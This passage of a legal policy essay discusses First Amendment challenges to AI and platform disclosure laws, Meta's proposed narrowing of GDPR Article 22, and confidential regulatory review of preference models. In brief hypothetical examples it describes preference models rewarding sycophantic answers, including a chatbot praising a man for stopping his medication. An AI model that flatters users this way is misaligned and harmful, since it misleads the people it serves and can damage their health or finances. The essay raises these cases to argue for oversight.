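Courts disagree about which test applies, and their recent rulings on disclosure laws point in different directions.

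| Case | What the company must disclose | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| *X Corp. v. Bonta* | How a social network moderates topics such as hate speech and misinformation | The Ninth Circuit blocked California's law in 2024 under strict scrutiny |
| *NetChoice v. Bonta* | The risks that an online service poses to children | The Ninth Circuit blocked this part of California's law under strict scrutiny |
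| *xAI v. Bonta* | A summary of training data | A judge refused to block AB 2013 in March 2026, and xAI appealed |
| *X Corp. v. James* | How a social network deals with hate speech, extremism and disinformation | A judge dismissed X's challenge to New York's law in August 2026 |
| *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* | Greenhouse gas emissions and climate-related financial risks | The Ninth Circuit let part of California's rules stand in November 2026 |

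The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, objected to the state's moderation reports because they made companies address "politically fraught topics". In New York, Judge John Cronan took a different view of a similar law. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s X Suit Against New York Law on Hate-Speech, Disinformation* (2026), he held that it only requires companies "to speak truthfully about their offerings". Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Says X Must Disclose Its Content Moderation Policies* (2026) adds that he considers speech capable of being commercial even when it touches on a public debate. His ruling doesn't bind the Ninth Circuit, where xAI's appeal is pending.

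xAI argues that AB 2013 deserves strict scrutiny because it is really an attempt to influence what models say. Its evidence is a legislative analysis that mentions finding and reducing bias. It also objects that the law exempts models for security, aircraft and national defence, which it considers a way of favouring some ideas over others.

Judge Bernal replied that the passage about biased data came from a supporter of the bill, and that nothing in the law itself suggests it is trying to influence outputs. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help people choose between models. He was inclined to see them as factual and uncontroversial, but applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases of misleading advertising. Under that test, he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but did not yet find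 it likely.

On 18 November 2026, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse this decision. The court had published no ruling by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). AB 2013 remains in force. In a brief supporting California, the Knight Institute, a free speech organisation, argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that give people accurate information about commercial products (summarised in *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

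The court's climate ruling hints at which disclosure duties it might accept. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court declined to block a duty to report a company's own emissions and those from the energy it buys. It found that two other duties probably violate the First Amendment: reporting indirect emissions from sources the company doesn't own or control, and publishing reports on climate-related financial risk.

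A company's statement that it gave user ratings a weight of 15% looks like a report of its own emissions, while an account of how much its assistant harms users' judgment looks more like a risk report. The analogy is loose, but it fits Sokhansanj and Arnold's advice that legislators ask for facts rather than judgments.

A law could follow this advice by requiring companies to report how often their preference model scored answer B higher in a given set of 500 pairs, rather than to give an opinion on whether their training encourages sycophancy. Tests on race or politics would be riskier than tests on business plans, because a court might consider them controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that courts have struck down cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk.

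Companies also have a better case against a law that makes them adopt the state's terms. In June 2026, New York's highest court concluded that another state law, on online hate speech, was probably constitutional because it didn't require companies to adopt the state's definition of "hateful conduct", as Bloomberg Law's *New York Online Hate Speech Law Clears First Amendment Hurdle* (2026) reports. So a regulator would be wise not to make a company call its own answers "manipulative".

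Compulsory self-assessments are at serious risk of being struck down under the First Amendment, and a compulsory statement of how an assistant should treat political topics might be too. Requirements to disclose facts about annotators, instructions, reward components and test scores are much more likely to survive, provided that the law connects those facts to a product people use.

### Meta's proposals for the Digital Omnibus

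In Europe, a company doesn't need to make many of these arguments if its system falls outside the legal definitions. For example, if its preference model never makes an automated decision with a significant effect, the company doesn't have to argue that an explanation would reveal its secrets.

The amendments in Meta's *Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025) include a new paragraph defining the effects that Article 22 of the GDPR covers. Meta also welcomes the European Commission's plan to let companies automate a decision under a contract even when a human could make it. Estonia's justice ministry registered the document as a letter from Meta on 18 December 2025, about a month after the Commission proposed the Omnibus.

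Under Meta's definition, an effect is "similarly significant" only if it is comparable to a legal effect and has a prolonged or permanent impact that may lead to systemic exclusion, significant financial consequences or reduced access to essential services. Unlike the regulators' 2017 guidelines, the definition requires a prolonged or permanent impact and leaves out effects on a person's behaviour or choices.

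If a personalised preference model repeatedly favoured replies that encouraged an indebted woman to borrow, she might still meet Meta's test because of the financial consequences. The man whose chatbot praises him for stopping his medication would find the test harder to meet, because he could suffer permanent damage to his health without being excluded from anything, losing much money or losing access to a service. Meta's definition could therefore exclude one of the few conversations in which Article 22 might protect a chatbot user.

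Meta says that companies need predictable rules and that regulators have gone too far by "equating any algorithm to an automated decision". The guidelines are unclear, so it has a point about predictability. But Meta presents its amendment as a summary of existing case law, including *SCHUFA*. It also calls the reading of Article 22 as a prohibition something "that has never existed" in the GDPR, even though the CJEU adopted that reading in *SCHUFA*.

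Meta also wanted to postpone fines for providers of general-purpose AI models until August 2028, but legislators did not grant the delay. These fines give companies a reason to comply with the AI Act's duty to record what a model is designed to optimise for.

### Confidential review

The usual compromise is to show sensitive information only to people who must keep it secret. In Europe, the AI Office already receives documents on these terms, as do data protection authorities and courts under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The Digital Omnibus has reopened arguments about trade secrets, but Pisonero Hernández, in *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*, reports that the member states' dispute was about a different law, the Data Act.

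Protective orders are a similar tool in American courts. xAI cites one from a lawsuit against OpenAI as evidence that training data is a trade secret. But such orders normally let the other side's lawyers examine the material, which shows that a company can reveal it to outsiders without publishing it. xAI complains that AB 2013 gives it no way to mark information as confidential, and LawAI, a research institute, confirms that the law has no exception for trade secrets. Adding one would presumably meet much of xAI's objection.

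Confidential review deals well with trade secrets, copying and most gaming. It saves companies little money, because they still have to compile the information. It also doesn't fully avoid the First Amendment objection. Perault points out that in *NetChoice v. Bonta* the Ninth Circuit applied the amendment even to reports that only the government would see.

The main complaint about confidential review is that the public stays uninformed. A lawyer quoted in the Knight Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that the companies building AI systems shouldn't also decide what the public learns about them. Confidential review would give officials a say in that decision, but the woman with the café plan would know no more than before.

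She would also have to trust that the officials were doing their job. The public learned how poorly New York City had enforced its hiring law only because the state's auditors checked the city's work. If only the company and one regulator could see information about a preference model, outsiders couldn't tell a careless review from a thorough one.

A regulator could reduce this problem by keeping the company's information secret and publishing its own findings. It might report that a company's combined rewards scored the flattering answer higher in 55% of pairs before an update and 70% after it. Competitors would learn how the system behaves, but not which weights or data produced that behaviour. The regulator could also publish its questions, list those the company refused to answer, and let a second team repeat the tests.

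Confidential review is not enough for some choices because they are not technical. An auditor can check whether a company gives approval the weight it claims, but has no special authority to say how much people's enjoyment of an answer should count against its accuracy. Users and critics can argue about that choice only if the company tells them it has made it.
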